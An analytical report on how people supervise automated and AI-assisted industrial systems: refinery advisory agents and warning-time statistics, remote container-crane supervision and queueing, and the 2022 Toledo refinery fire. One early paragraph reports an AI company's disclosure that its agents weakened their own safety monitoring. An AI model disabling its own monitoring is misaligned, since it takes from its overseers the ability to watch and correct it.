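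Approving an agent's actions in advance can be reasonable, since engineers approve interlocks the same way. But an agent's diagnosis can be much harder to check afterwards than whether a reading crossed an interlock's limit. The clearest published example of a closed-loop action in Experion Cognition is replacing a drifted sensor's reading with a calculated value. Suppose a level gauge reads 80%, while a calculation from the flows in and out gives 60%. If the gauge is wrong, the replacement keeps the process steady. But if a flow meter is wrong and the vessel really is filling, the replacement hides the rise from every control loop and alarm that uses the value. The safety instrumented system (SIS) should still act, but the operator would have lost the chance to act first.

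In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Honeywell's plant agents are much less able to do this, because they work from responses that experts have verified, have no internet connection and run separately from the core control software. Experion also has no access to the safety controller by default, and a plant that changed this would lose much of the protection.

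### What is a ten-minute warning worth?

The best evidence on warning times comes from TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Its delayed coker, a unit that cracks heavy residual oil with heat, depends on a steam-driven compressor. When the steam pressure dips, the compressor can trip and shut the unit down, and the refinery then has to burn off gas in a flare. With enough notice, operators can prevent this by cutting the steam to less important equipment.

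By November 2025 the Operations Assistant had predicted five pressure dips an average of 12 minutes ahead, according to Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025). That met the target of 10 to 15 minutes, though the team thought 15 to 25 would be better. In June 2026 the refinery's process control specialist, Thomas Klein, reported in Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) that the models were predicting dips 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, and that operators had acted on at least two alerts. He also said that accuracy "increased by 85%", which could mean that it rose to 85% or nearly doubled.

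The refinery's report of five dips it had to deal with is better evidence than a projection. But neither account gives the number of dips the tool missed or how often it gave false warnings.

An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. A unit has 20 pressure dips a year. The tool checks for a coming dip every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year. It catches 16 of the 20, with an average warning of 12 minutes, and it gives a false warning in only 1% of the other checks. That 1% still comes to about 525 false warnings, so

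share of warnings that are real = 16 / (16 + 525) = 3%

If four crews share the work equally, each sees about 135 warnings a year, of which four are real. Operators would probably stop cutting steam in response, and then the 12 minutes would not help. Overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure for rare events. This tool is right in 99% of its checks, but a tool that never gave a warning would be right in 99.96%.

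Engineers can make the tool wait for stronger signs before it gives a warning. False warnings might then fall to 50 a year, and the number of dips caught to 10. One warning in six would be real, but half the dips would come without a warning, and the warnings would probably come later because stronger signs take longer to develop. A supplier can lengthen the warning time by accepting more false warnings, or cut false warnings by missing more dips, so a buyer needs all of these figures for the same version of the tool.

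Even the average warning time can mislead. If a tool catches five dips 12 minutes ahead, and a better version catches those just as early plus another five 2 minutes ahead, the average drops from 12 minutes to 7. If operators need 8 minutes to cut the steam safely, the five extra warnings come too late for them to do so.

False warnings also add to the alarms that refineries are spending money to reduce. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) describes one refinery that did this with alarm-management software. False warnings do more harm when an agent acts on them. In the example, an agent that responded to every warning would cut the steam unnecessarily 525 times a year.

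### Agents that only advise

Operators can ignore bad advice, so a plant can discover that an advisory tool is weak with less harm. At Port Arthur, another model predicted the filling of the coker's drums with 75% accuracy. The refinery dropped it because the right time to switch drums also depended on conditions the model didn't include. If an agent had been switching the drums itself, the refinery might have learned this from a badly timed switch.

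The refinery is still evaluating a tool that gives guidance on alarms. The tool covers more than 300 measurement points on the coker and uses plant diagrams and past alarms to show what happened before and which response worked best. TotalEnergies' experts checked and approved the guidance, and Klein said it was especially valuable to new operators.

ControlRooms, a company in Texas, launched a system in September 2026 with four agents that detect unusual behaviour, suggest solutions, record operators' observations and write summaries for the next shift. The announcement, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* in Chemical Online, says ControlRooms is in use at over 30 plants and does not describe the agents acting on equipment. People therefore appear to take every action themselves, but the agents affect what they know when they act.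 If a shift summary omits that the last crew switched off an alarm for maintenance, the next crew may rely on that alarm. The company also says that every alert and resolution makes the agents smarter, so test results may no longer apply a few months later.

Honeywell may end up closer to this model than its talk of autonomous control rooms suggests. Kapur said in April 2026 that the company would probably build systems that are "more augmented and less autonomous", as Lichtenberg reports.

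### Can an agent replace experience?

Honeywell bases its case for agents largely on the loss of experienced staff. By its figures, about 40% of industrial workers will retire within a decade, and a plant's performance varies by 10% to 25% between shifts. Operators can supervise hundreds of variables in steady conditions, but can actively follow only three to five during a start-up or an upset. Jason Urso, Honeywell's technology chief for process automation, said the software lets a less experienced operator act as if a 30-year veteran were there too. In its June announcement, Honeywell also said the software can increase each operator's "scope of responsibilities".

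Inexperienced operators are the least able to notice when the agent is wrong. This is a serious concern, but they could still do better with the agent than without it. Suppose that out of 100 upsets, a novice alone would handle 70 correctly, a veteran alone 90 and the agent 95. A novice who accepts everything the agent proposes would handle 95 correctly, more than the veteran alone. A veteran who uses the agent and corrects three of its five mistakes, without overruling any correct decisions, would handle 98.

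So Honeywell could be right about average performance even if the plant loses a safeguard. The novice catches none of the agent's five mistakes, so only the automatic protection is left to deal with them. Many plants would reasonably accept mistakes that lose a few hours of production, but an average of 95 isn't good enough if one mistake could start a fire. Veterans gained their skill partly by handling upsets, so in the longer term, a novice who watches an agent handle them may never learn to do it.

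The case for giving each operator more units to supervise is weaker. Upsets often happen together, since a dip in the power supply can disturb several units at once. An operator who took on a second unit because the agents make ordinary days easy would then have to check two diagnoses in the time previously available for one.

Klein's experience somewhat supports using agents to guide new operators, especially where experts have checked the guidance. It doesn't support putting those operators in charge of more equipment. Before doing that, a plant could run drills on a training simulator in which the agent is occasionally wrong, and count how many of its errors novices and veterans catch. Researchers use the same method in experiments on reliance and takeover. Honeywell and its pilot customers have not published such a test.

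## How do people supervise automated cranes?

In a highly automated storage yard, one remote crane operator may already be responsible for ten or more cranes, most of them working unwatched. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* counts 76 terminals with some automated operation, about 9% of the world's main container terminals. Nearly all the evidence on how people supervise these cranes concerns conventional automation, not learned controllers.

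### What the crane does by itself

A yard crane can do almost the whole job alone. It travels along its storage block, lowers its spreader (the frame that grips a container by the corners), lifts the box and stacks it. As at Altenwerder, people mostly step in when the crane loads or unloads a truck, since truck drivers don't always park in exactly the right place and may be standing nearby. Felixstowe, in England, bought yard cranes that could work fully automatically, but a remote operator carries out the lift to or from the vehicle, according to SCPHA's *Port of Felixstowe Bolsters Operations with Arrival of New AeRTG Cranes*. Using an operator for this step is partly a choice, because yard cranes could already pick up and land containers on trucks automatically by November 2018, according to Henriksson's *Next level remote operations*. Henriksson worked for ABB, which sells crane automation.

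Quay cranes are harder to automate because the ship moves while they work. *智慧港口数智化技术指南（第一版）*, a 2026 guide to port technology from China's Ministry of Transport, lists the automated movements that the ministry considers ready for general use. These are travelling along the quay, running the trolley out and back, hoisting, and picking up or setting down containers on the land side. The list excludes picking up and setting down containers on the ship, unlocking them there, and lifting the ship's hatch covers.

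Many remote-controlled quay cranes have less automation than this. In *远在千米之外就能吊运集装箱，这是怎么做到的？*, Zhou, Du and Li (2026) describe operators at the Chinese port of Fuzhou who use joysticks in a control centre to hoist containers and move the crane. The port company DP World plans a similar system in Fremantle, Australia, where drivers will control the cranes manually from a nearby office, according to *A win for remote crane operation* (2026). With these systems, each operator still drives one crane at a time.

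### From a stopped crane to a working one

Suppose a yard crane is about to set a container on a truck that has stopped half a metre too far forward. The crane's sensors can't match the truck to the programmed position, so the crane stops with the container still in the air. This is an exception, so the crane's software sends a request for help.

The request waits in a queue until an operator is free, and operators can work with different cranes. At terminals with equipment from the crane maker Konecranes, they log in at any desk at the start of a shift and switch between cranes as needed (Konecranes 2024).

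The operator who takes the request probably hasn't been watching this crane. They have to use the onboard camera views and automation system information at the desk to work out what the crane was doing, why it stopped, and whether anyone is close to the load. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness and have tested it in experiments with remote operators. The operator might then ask the truck driver to reverse, or take the joystick and guide the container down.

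Before handing the crane back, the operator has to make sure the software's records match the actual position of the containers. If the operator returned a container to the yard but the software lists it as loaded, the crane may later try to put another container in the same place, which at best causes a second exception.

On the quay, a terminal can divide this work between two people. In the arrangement Henriksson describes, a remote checker takes over a problem with a container while the crane operator skips that container and unloads the next. The checker's main job is to confirm which containers have come off the ship. Dividing the work keeps the crane busy, but both people are changing the same work plan and need to see each other's changes immediately.

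Supervision by exception works only for trouble that the equipment detects. Suppose a container is still locked to its truck when the crane starts to lift it. If a sensor detects the extra weight, the crane stops and an operator checks. If no sensor does, the crane may lift the truck too, and the operator responsible for that crane may be looking at another one.

### Learning not to interfere

Two operators have described the work in videos that ABB published to promote its remote cranes. The trade outlet Port Technology International reported on both in undated articles that may be several years old. One of them, Ben den Otter, had moved from a crane cab to a control room at Maasvlakte II, an automated terminal in Rotterdam. In the article *Watch Part Two of ABB’s #RemoteCraneOperators Series*, he says he found it very difficult at first to let the crane do its job: "you want to take over,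 but you can't do that". He later got used to it.

Den Otter doesn't say whether a rule stopped him from taking over or whether taking over merely slowed the work. A needless takeover wastes some time, so a terminal has good reason to discourage it. But an operator who has learned to leave the crane alone may also hesitate when something is wrong, like the staff at Yokkaichi who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI. To deal with this, a terminal could tell operators that nobody will criticise them for an unnecessary stop, even if it discourages unnecessary driving.

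Eric Gonzales supervised yard cranes at Long Beach Container Terminal in California. In Port Technology International's *Watch ABB’s Final #RemoteCraneOperators Video*, he says, "We are working three desks right now and we are babysitting 32 cranes", which he calls "quite a big number". That is about 11 cranes per desk. Both men appear in a supplier's advertising, which is unlikely to show the worst days, so their remarks about difficulty are more believable than their general satisfaction.

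### How many cranes can one person supervise?

ABB now puts the figure at around 25 automated yard cranes per operator, but the terminals it supplies seem to have fewer cranes per operator than that. In a 2025 interview with Myszka and Opłocki in *Think again!*, ABB's Thomas Kumm said that "less than a handful" of people manage all 54 yard cranes at Maasvlakte II. If that means four people, each manages 13 or 14 cranes, close to the older Long Beach figure.

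ABB still gives a ratio of one operator to one quay crane, because so many of the tasks need a person. In May 2026 it introduced a system that uses sensors and AI to pick up and set down containers over the ship. ABB says operators will be able to supervise several quay cranes with it, but its announcement doesn't name any terminal that uses the system. According to Maritime Gateway's *PSA's vision for a smarter and more resilient port ecosystem*, the Singapore port company PSA said that removing and fitting the lashings that secure containers on board also still requires people.

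A ratio of cranes to operators means little without knowing how often the cranes need help. If 25 cranes each needed help three times an hour for 1.5 minutes, they would create about 113 minutes of work every hour, nearly enough to occupy two operators. For one operator to handle all 25 and be busy no more than 80% of the time, each crane could need help only about 1.3 times an hour.

### Three operators and a queue

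The Danish engineer Agner Erlang developed a formula for telephone exchanges, now called Erlang C, that shows how long callers wait for a free operator. It also works for cranes. Take the 32 cranes and three desks at Long Beach, and suppose each crane raises three exceptions an hour that take an average of 1.5 minutes each. Only the numbers of cranes and desks are real. The operators' workload is

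a = 96 exceptions an hour × 1.5 minutes / 60 = 2.4

which means that an average of 2.4 operators would be busy at any moment. For three operators, the formula is

chance of having to wait = X / (1 + a + a²/2 + X), where X = (a³/6) × 3/(3 − a)

mean wait = chance of having to wait × 1.5 minutes / (3 − a)

When a is 2.4, X is 11.5 and the chance of waiting is 65%. The mean wait is 0.65 × 1.5 / 0.6, or about 1.6 minutes.

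If each crane raises 20% more exceptions, perhaps because worn equipment stops more often, the workload rises to 2.88, the chance of having to wait rises to 93%, and the mean wait becomes 0.93 × 1.5 / 0.12, or about 11.6 minutes. The share of time operators are busy rises from 80% to 96%. Their spare capacity, which clears any queue that builds up, falls from 0.6 of an operator to 0.12.

The formula exaggerates the second result. A wait of 11.6 minutes implies that about 22 of the 32 cranes are in the queue, and the formula assumes that exceptions keep arriving at the same rate anyway. In reality a stopped crane can't raise another exception. A version of the calculation that allows for this gives much shorter waits:

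| Operators | Exceptions per crane-hour | Mean wait, Erlang C | Mean wait if stopped cranes raise no exceptions | Average number of cranes stopped in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.6 min | 0.6 min | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 11.6 min | 1.1 min | 4.4 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.6 min | 0.3 min | 3.1 |

The last two columns are more realistic for a yard, but they leave out the trucks waiting beside the stopped cranes. In both versions the wait rises by much more than 20%, and adding a fourth operator more than offsets the increase. A terminal that wants to keep control on bad days should therefore have someone who can quickly take a fourth desk, even if that person does other work most of the time.

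Breaks matter for the same reason. In the undated article *Off the dock*, Hughes quotes ABB's head of port sales as saying that breaks can limit stress and that colleagues can easily take over a resting operator's cranes. In the first version of the example, the two operators left during a break would have enough work for 2.4 operators. The queue would grow until enough cranes had stopped to slow the arrival of new exceptions.

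### When many cranes stop together

Both calculations assume that exceptions arise independently, but fog can stop many cranes within minutes. Suppose it stops 12 at once while all three operators are free. Three cranes get help immediately, three wait 1.5 minutes, three wait 3 minutes and the last three wait 4.5 minutes. If the same 12 exceptions had come five minutes apart, none would have waited. Fog also obscures the camera views, so each case may take longer. If each took 3 minutes, the last three cranes would wait 9 minutes.

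A network fault is worse because it can stop the cranes and also cut off their operators. Thomas Rucker, a manager at Manzanillo International Terminal in Panama, told Hughes that a conventional terminal can fall back on radio calls to the drivers. When an automated terminal loses the connection to a crane, he said, "you are at full stop". Extra operators don't help until the link returns. If all 32 cranes in the example then need a 1.5-minute check before restarting, the last will wait 15 minutes.

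The system that assigns the work can also fail. In *Distributed Remote Control System for Port Crane Based on Centralized Decentralization*, Chen and Yang (2024) describe yard cranes that depend on a central control system and on separate software that assigns cranes to desks. If either fails, or if someone changes its configuration, all remote control can stop. Their solution moves connection decisions to the individual cranes and desks, so that one fault affects less of the yard.

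The network matters even more when operators work far from the cranes. At Yangshan Phase IV, an automated terminal near Shanghai with 121 yard cranes, operators can work from a centre more than 30 kilometres away, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Yangshan Port Phase IV boasts world-class efficiency* (2026). They can control the cranes over a fibre link but can't walk out to one that has stopped, so the terminal still needs people on site to handle problems that operators can't resolve using the cameras.

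### Is the automated terminal safer or faster?

For its 2024 report on ports, GAO asked 34 port stakeholders about the effects of automation. Between 12 and 22 of them said automation can make terminals safer by keeping people away from heavy machines. One terminal operator had seen two or three injuries a month before automating its gantry cranes and none in the months since, though GAO doesn't give the number of months. Automation plausibly explains the drop, because workers in an office are out of the cranes' reach.

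Most stakeholders (at least 23) said automation can increase capacity and efficiency, but a few (3 to 11) said the equipment may be less productive than conventional machines. Two terminal operators were surprised that their automated equipment was still slower after several years. A few stakeholders also said that people have to handle exceptions and possibly more frequent maintenance problems. One terminal tried remote yard cranes but went back to conventional ones because the work was slower and the operators liked it less. Auckland's port later gave up its driverless carriers.

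These interviews show what can happen, but not how often. GAO chose the ports partly for their size. Of the 34 stakeholders, 25 were ports or terminal operators, which may have reasons to defend their investments, and only two were unions. GAO found no available performance data and too few studies since 2018 to draw broad conclusions.

Newer figures from China are more impressive but hard to interpret. The Shanghai government says Yangshan's control system makes the terminal about 30% more efficient than traditional operations. Lin-gang Special Area's *Yangshan Deep-Water Port boosts efficiency with remote operations* puts the same terminal's productivity at 213% of a conventional terminal's. Neither source defines its measure or identifies the conventional terminals, so the two figures may measure different things. In China Daily's *Container port in Xiamen model for automated operations*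 (2026), a manager at another automated terminal claims 20% higher efficiency with 70% fewer frontline staff.

A terminal may be able to achieve a similar gain without new cranes. Port Houston improved yard crane productivity by up to 20% with software that assigns jobs to its 142 existing cranes, according to Container News' *Collaboration lifts yard crane productivity at Port Houston*. The figure comes from the software's rollout and is a maximum, so it isn't directly comparable with Xiamen's. Still, it suggests that studies of automated cranes should separate the effects of better planning and removing the driver.

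Fuzhou is another reason not to equate automation with speed. It came first in the 2025 container port performance index from the World Bank and S&P Global, although people drive its quay cranes by joystick. Kumm, whose company sells the automatic alternative, told Myszka and Opłocki that a manual operator can outperform automated machinery for short periods, but that automation's advantage is consistency. That fits GAO's mixed answers fairly well, since a terminal with steady work would gain more from consistency than one with frequent exceptions.

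### Where learned systems are at work

Terminals use AI for recognition as well as for planning and prediction. At Xiamen, cameras on the quay cranes use AI to read container numbers and spot damage, and clerks monitor the results indoors. China's Ministry of Transport rates this technology as ready for general use. A mistake usually puts a wrong entry in the records, which a clerk can correct if someone notices before the container leaves.

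Driverless trucks give AI more direct influence over moving equipment. Trans.info's *Felixstowe to expand autonomous truck fleet to 100 units* reports that Felixstowe ordered a third batch in July 2026, which will bring its fleet to 100. The trucks work among vehicles with drivers. Six trucks without cabs do the same in Hong Kong, using cameras and what Maritime Professional's *HPH Trust Unveils Hong Kong’s First Autonomous Truck Fleet* (2026) calls "AI-driven algorithms". The Chinese ministry is more cautious about such traffic. It says that driverless trucks sharing roads with the terminal's own drivers are at the demonstration stage, and that mixing them with trucks from outside the port still needs research.

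Neither port has explained which parts of its trucks' software were learned. The part that recognises people and vehicles in camera images probably was, because trained networks are the standard method for that. Engineers may still have written the rules for braking and steering. In that case the trucks are not fully learned controllers, but those rules can still make a truck brake or steer wrongly if the learned part fails to detect a person.

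PortCalls' *ICTSI launches AI-powered yard management solution at MICT* reports that the Manila International Container Terminal plans its yard with AI software that works out efficient stacking positions and sends work instructions to users. In 2026, the supplier Kaleris launched a tool that lets planners set a yard strategy by conversing with it, according to Port Technology International's *Kaleris launches Yard Intelligence Suite for terminals*. AI agents that run a terminal's scheduling or safety management are further off, and the Chinese ministry lists them as a research goal.

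Researchers have also trained programs to dispatch vehicles, which means deciding which vehicle goes to which crane and when. *PortAgent* (2025), which proposes using a language model instead, points out that a terminal has to retrain such a program on its own data to maintain performance. Good performance at one port is therefore weak evidence that a program will perform well at another, and a major change to a terminal's layout may also require retraining.

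Learned systems could also make exceptions more likely to happen at the same time. This is an inference from how the systems work, since no terminal has published the figures. If 100 trucks run the same recognition software, an update that makes it misread wet road markings could stop many of them in the first heavy rain. A terminal can reduce this risk by installing each update on a few trucks first and counting their exceptions in rain, fog and darkness before updating the rest.

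## Why did the operators at Toledo lose control?

For almost 12 hours on 20 September 2022, alarms at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, came faster than the board operators could deal with them. A crane operator with a queue of exceptions can leave the waiting cranes standing, but the board operators couldn't do the same because the process kept running. That evening two brothers, Ben and Max Morrissey, died in a fire after releasing flammable liquid from an overfull drum.

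The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) reconstructs the day from control system data, radio traffic and interviews. The automation it describes was conventional and did not use learned controllers.

### A leak in the morning

Naphtha, a light liquid used to make petrol, left the top of the refinery's crude distillation tower as vapour, condensed, and collected in an overhead drum with some water. From there the naphtha normally went to a hydrotreater, which removed sulphur, and to a gas plant, where it washed sulphur compounds out of gas. A third line led to storage.

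On the evening of 19 September, a board operator partly closed the valve that let water out of the overhead drum. The refinery had fitted a new water gauge that summer, and nobody had told the operators that water would now spill into the naphtha line at a reading of 69% instead of 100%. The reading reached 69% shortly before midnight, and water began flowing into the gas plant with the naphtha.

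The water upset the gas plant, which sent surges of liquid towards the hydrotreater. The pressure opened a relief valve at about 3:20 a.m. After 7 a.m. a second relief valve began opening and closing so violently that the pipes shook. At 7:48 outside operators asked to route the flow around that section. The refinery coordinator, who was in charge of the control room, agreed at 7:55. By then a leak had started so close to the bypass valve that nobody could reach the valve. At 8:12 a small drain pipe broke off and about 29 tonnes of naphtha escaped. Outside operators sprayed the naphtha with water, which probably kept it from igniting, and the refinery shut down the hydrotreater.

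The crude tower stayed in operation. Board operators closed the naphtha valve to the gas plant and opened a bypass that carried gas around the plant to the fuel gas drum. Gases from several units mix in this drum before they go to the furnaces and boilers. The gas inlet to the plant's absorber tower stayed open, so if that tower filled with liquid, the liquid could now run through the bypass into the drum.

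### The change of crude

With storage as the only outlet for naphtha, the crude tower was unstable all day. Its pressure exceeded its lowest relief valve setting 11 times during the day shift. Between 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers discussed shutting the tower down or putting it on circulation, in which the feed stops and the oil already inside keeps moving at a lower temperature. They decided against both. One of them wrote an email summarising the meeting but never sent it, and the night shift doesn't seem to have heard about either option.

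At 4:56 p.m. a night-shift board operator began cutting the light crude, which made up about a third of the feed. Light crude yields more naphtha, so reducing it was a reasonable aim with the hydrotreater down. But the flow fell to zero within 15 minutes, and a pump automatically replaced it with heavy crude to keep the total feed steady. When the new mixture reached the tower, temperatures rose quickly and the tower's cooling loops began to fail. Light material still in the tower turned to vapour and condensed in the overhead drum, so the cut briefly increased naphtha production. The drum's level rose from 47% to 89% within about five minutes.

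If the drum overfilled, liquid could reach a compressor and shut down another unit. The two board operators knew that a vessel beyond the gas plant was only about a third full, so at 5:41 they opened the naphtha valve to the gas plant. They didn't know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the absorber tower. The tower began to fill, and its high-level alarms sounded at 5:53. At 6:06 a board operator shelved the alarms, temporarily removing them from the active list. The overflow began three minutes later.

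| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:09 | Naphtha begins to flow into the fuel gas drum |
| 6:10 | The drum's first high-level alarms sound |
| 6:15 | A second, more urgent level alarm sounds |
| 6:16 | A board operator radios the outside operators to check the drum |
| 6:17 | They open its drains to the flare system and the sewer |
| 6:20 | Black smoke from the crude furnace shows that naphtha has overflowed the drum |
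| 6:21 | A board operator tells them to drain it "as fast as you guys can" |
| 6:24 | Someone reports a fire under another furnace |
| 6:27 | The refinery coordinator orders the whole refinery shut down |
| 6:30 | A gas detector's horn sounds near the drum, but a configuration error has disabled the alarm in the control room |
| 6:32 | The brothers open small valves that release naphtha to the ground |
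| 6:35 | A board operator, relying on a level meter that misreads, radios that the level may be falling |
| 6:36 | An outside operator reports that the level is still high |
| 6:38 | The brothers open a larger maintenance valve, having removed its cover |
| 6:39 | The detector shows enough vapour in the air to burn |
| 6:43 | It shows this again, and the reading stays there |
| 6:46 | The vapour ignites, probably at the crude furnace |

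The outside operators didn't know that the control room had sent naphtha to the gas plant. Liquid in the fuel gas drum had usually been a mixture of water and amines, which doesn't burn but can give off toxic hydrogen sulphide. The shift supervisor thought this was the same mixture, and the brothers may have thought so too. They wore breathing equipment and sprayed the liquid with water, which would have been sensible precautions against hydrogen sulphide.

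### Why draining could not succeed

The naphtha flow to the gas plant went above the top of its meter's range, 18,700 barrels a day, or 13 barrels a minute. BP estimated that the drain to the flare system, which is closed to the air, could remove about 9,800 barrels a day, or 6.8 a minute. The drum was therefore gaining at least

13.0 − 6.8 = 6.2 barrels a minute

Based on its dimensions, the drum could hold about 130 barrels. At 13 barrels a minute, it would fill in 10 minutes, close to the 11 minutes between the first naphtha and the first smoke. Fully opening the closed drain at 6:09 would have delayed the overflow by at most about 11 minutes.

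The U.S. Chemical Safety Board correctly concluded that draining to a closed system couldn't keep up, but its conclusion leaves out the sewer. The sewer drain could take an estimated 15,600 barrels a day more, bringing the total drain capacity to 25,400. That would have been enough for a flow of 18,700, but the true flow may have been much higher, because the refinery's new owner later estimated that the naphtha valve could pass 30,000. In any case, naphtha in an open sewer gives off vapour. The gas detector reached its alarm limit about two minutes before the brothers' first release to the ground, so some of the early vapour may have come from the sewer, although these times are approximate.

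The board operators needed to close the naphtha valve, which they could do from the console. With no more naphtha arriving, the closed drain could have emptied a full drum in about 19 minutes. A board operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve at 7:04, 18 minutes after the fire started.

### Fifty-two alarms every ten minutes

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m. the console received 3,712 alarms:

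3,712 alarms / 72 ten-minute periods = about 52 per period

ISA-18.2, the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation, sets the threshold for an alarm flood at 10 alarms in 10 minutes. The limit reflects an estimate that people can analyse and respond to at most about one alarm a minute. This is a rule of thumb, since one alarm may need only a glance while another may take half an hour to deal with.

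ISA-18.2 recommends that a console be in alarm flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. Since 1% of 30 days is 7.2 hours, a console could be in flood for seven hours of a single shift and still meet the target if the rest of the month was quiet. Toledo's console met the standard's monthly targets for most of 2022 before the accident. A monthly average can help engineers find alarms that go off needlessly every day, but it is a poor guide to how operators will cope with a major upset.

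EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial plant owners, also sets limits for the period after an upset. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with", and more than 100 as "definitely excessive" and likely to make operators stop using the alarm system. Toledo's average for the day falls in the first range. In the 75 minutes before the fire, the console received 765 alarms, an average of 102 every ten minutes. If each alarm took one operator a minute, the two board operators could have dealt with about one in five.

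The flood probably explains much of the six-minute delay between the drum's first alarm and the radio call. It does less to explain why the naphtha valve stayed open, because the board operators had opened that valve themselves. They needed to connect what they had done at 5:41 with a rising level in a different part of the refinery. A display comparing the flows into and out of each vessel might have helped. The Board had recommended one to BP after an overfilled tower led to an explosion that killed 15 people at the company's Texas City refinery in 2005.

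The most frequent alarm of the last hour pointed to the source. It signaled high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, and at 6:30 it went off 22 times in a minute. Investigators found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

The Board argues that standard techniques, such as deadbands, would have made the flood more manageable. A deadband stops an alarm from resetting until the reading has moved well back inside its limit. For example, an alarm at 70% might reset only at 67%, so a level hovering around 70% would set it off once instead of dozens of times. But these techniques would probably not have been enough alone. Six alarms produced 47% of the 765 activations. Even if the refinery had eliminated all six, about 54 activations every ten minutes would have remained, more than five times the flood threshold.

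Engineers can also program the system to suppress groups of alarms that no longer matter, such as low-flow alarms on a unit that has shut down. They have to choose the groups carefully. The absorber tower was in a unit that was supposed to be bypassed, so suppressing all of that unit's alarms could have hidden the tower's rising level.

### Authority to stop, and nobody to say when

BP's rules gave every worker the right and the responsibility to stop unsafe work. Some operating procedures also gave qualified operators "full authority" to shut a unit down. Some operators told investigators that they had stopped work in the past.

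In the morning, operators asked for permission. As the pipes shook, one radioed, "I really need somebody to ok me to block that PSV in", meaning he wanted to isolate the relief valve. He had good reason to ask, because isolating a relief valve can remove protection from the equipment behind it. Workers had the right to stop a dangerous job, but it wasn't clear from that right who could reroute a refinery's flows. The bypass valve became unreachable while the outside operators waited.

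By the evening, stopping the crude tower would have meant reversing a decision that managers and engineers had made a few hours earlier. The night shift didn't know how seriously the managers and engineers had considered a shutdown. The Board points out that stop-work authority often requires one employee, under stress, to disagree with a group.

The refinery also had no written limits for when problems in the tower required a shutdown. One board operator thought the situation was a "normal upset" and that "we can get this". The night coordinator later said he had never seen the refinery run with those units down and had no technical guidance for it. After the accident, the new owner wrote a procedure that set pressure limits for shutting the tower down or putting it on circulation. According to the Board, those limits would have required one or the other before noon on 20 September.

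When liquid reached the furnaces, the coordinator immediately ordered the shutdown, which he later called "a very easy decision". His order cut the fuel to the furnaces and boilers, but the naphtha valve stayed open for another 37 minutes. The operators had used their authority without knowing which flow they most needed to stop.

Pressure to keep producing may have contributed. An independent panel found in 2007 that Toledo's hourly workers widely believed production took priority over process safety. That evidence is old, and the Board doesn't report that anyone in 2022 feared punishment for a shutdown. But one reason the board operators opened the naphtha valve was to keep the compressor running.

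Written limits could matter even more with a learned controller, although this is an inference. A controller that compensates well for a growing problem could keep the pressure normal until its valves had no further to move. The plant would therefore need a limit on how far the controller had moved the valves, as well as on pressure.

### The interlock that BP left out

When BP designed the gas plant, engineers considered an interlock to close the naphtha valve if the level in the absorber tower got too high. Safety reviewers deleted it in September 2016. A project note called automatic closure "good design" but concluded that only a relief valve was needed. The reviewers treated a high level mainly as a cause of excess pressure. A relief valve can keep a tower from bursting, but it doesn't stop liquid from leaving through a gas pipe partway up.

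The Board says the design studies never identified an overflow into the fuel gas drum, but its own timeline makes this less clear. In a 2015 design document, designers decided against automatic overfill protection for the tower even though hydrocarbon would flow into the fuel gas system if the tower overfilled. At least some of them therefore seem to have known that liquid could get there and thought the other safeguards were enough.

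BP had several chances to reconsider. It had begun keeping the bypass partly open in normal operation, and in 2019 it fitted an automatic valve there. The reviewers of that change recorded no new hazards. That November, after the refinery lost steam, naphtha overflowed through the bypass into the fuel gas drum. The investigation recommended measures against a blockage in another tower but none to prevent another overflow. Three months later, a team renewing the gas plant's safety analysis left out the incident because the crude unit's analysis covered the fuel gas drum, but that analysis had been finished before the overflow.

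### Was it unrealistic to rely on people?

The Board advises companies not to "unrealistically rely on human intervention". But people can sometimes prevent this kind of accident, and the 2019 overflow is the best evidence of that. In 2019, board operators had opened the same valve for the same reason, but they stopped the flow before any naphtha reached the furnaces. The outside operators who sprayed the leak on the morning of the accident probably also prevented a fire.

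Two overflows are too few to estimate how often operators would succeed, and the operators had less time in 2022 because the absorber tower's bottom outlet was closed. Still, 16 minutes passed between the tower's high-level alarms and the overflow, which would be plenty of time for an operator at a quiet console who had practised the response. At the evening's average rate, about 160 alarms arrived in those 16 minutes. The refinery had no procedure for a high level in the fuel gas drum, and closing the naphtha valve would have brought back the problem the operators had opened it to solve.

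A working interlock would have closed the valve without anyone having to diagnose the overflow, though an interlock can fail or someone can bypass it. The overhead drum would then have started filling again, and the compressor might have shut down, so the operators would still have had to bring the crude tower under control. But losing the compressor would have been much better than sending naphtha into lit furnaces.

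The Board is therefore right about this valve, but the case for automatic protection is weaker where the right action depends on the cause of the upset, as it did when operators were trying to steady the crude tower. A company should count an operator's response as a safeguard only if the operator could carry it out during the upset that makes it necessary. At Toledo, the upset that filled the tower also caused the alarm flood.

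### What has changed since

Ohio Refining Company, which took over the refinery in February 2023, issued a new alarm policy that June. The policy called for suppressing irrelevant alarms after a unit trips, but it still measured alarm floods as a share of each month. After the U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected, the company added the EEMUA limits. According to the Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the company now measures floods daily as well as monthly, and engineers review every case in which a console receives more than a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The company has also been checking whether each alarm is needed and correctly set, which, according to the summary, has led to a significant improvement at the crude unit's console.

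The Board accepted these measures in December 2024, but the summary gives no alarm counts from before and after. Running the recorded data from 20 September 2022 through the new settings and counting the remaining alarms would test the measures directly.

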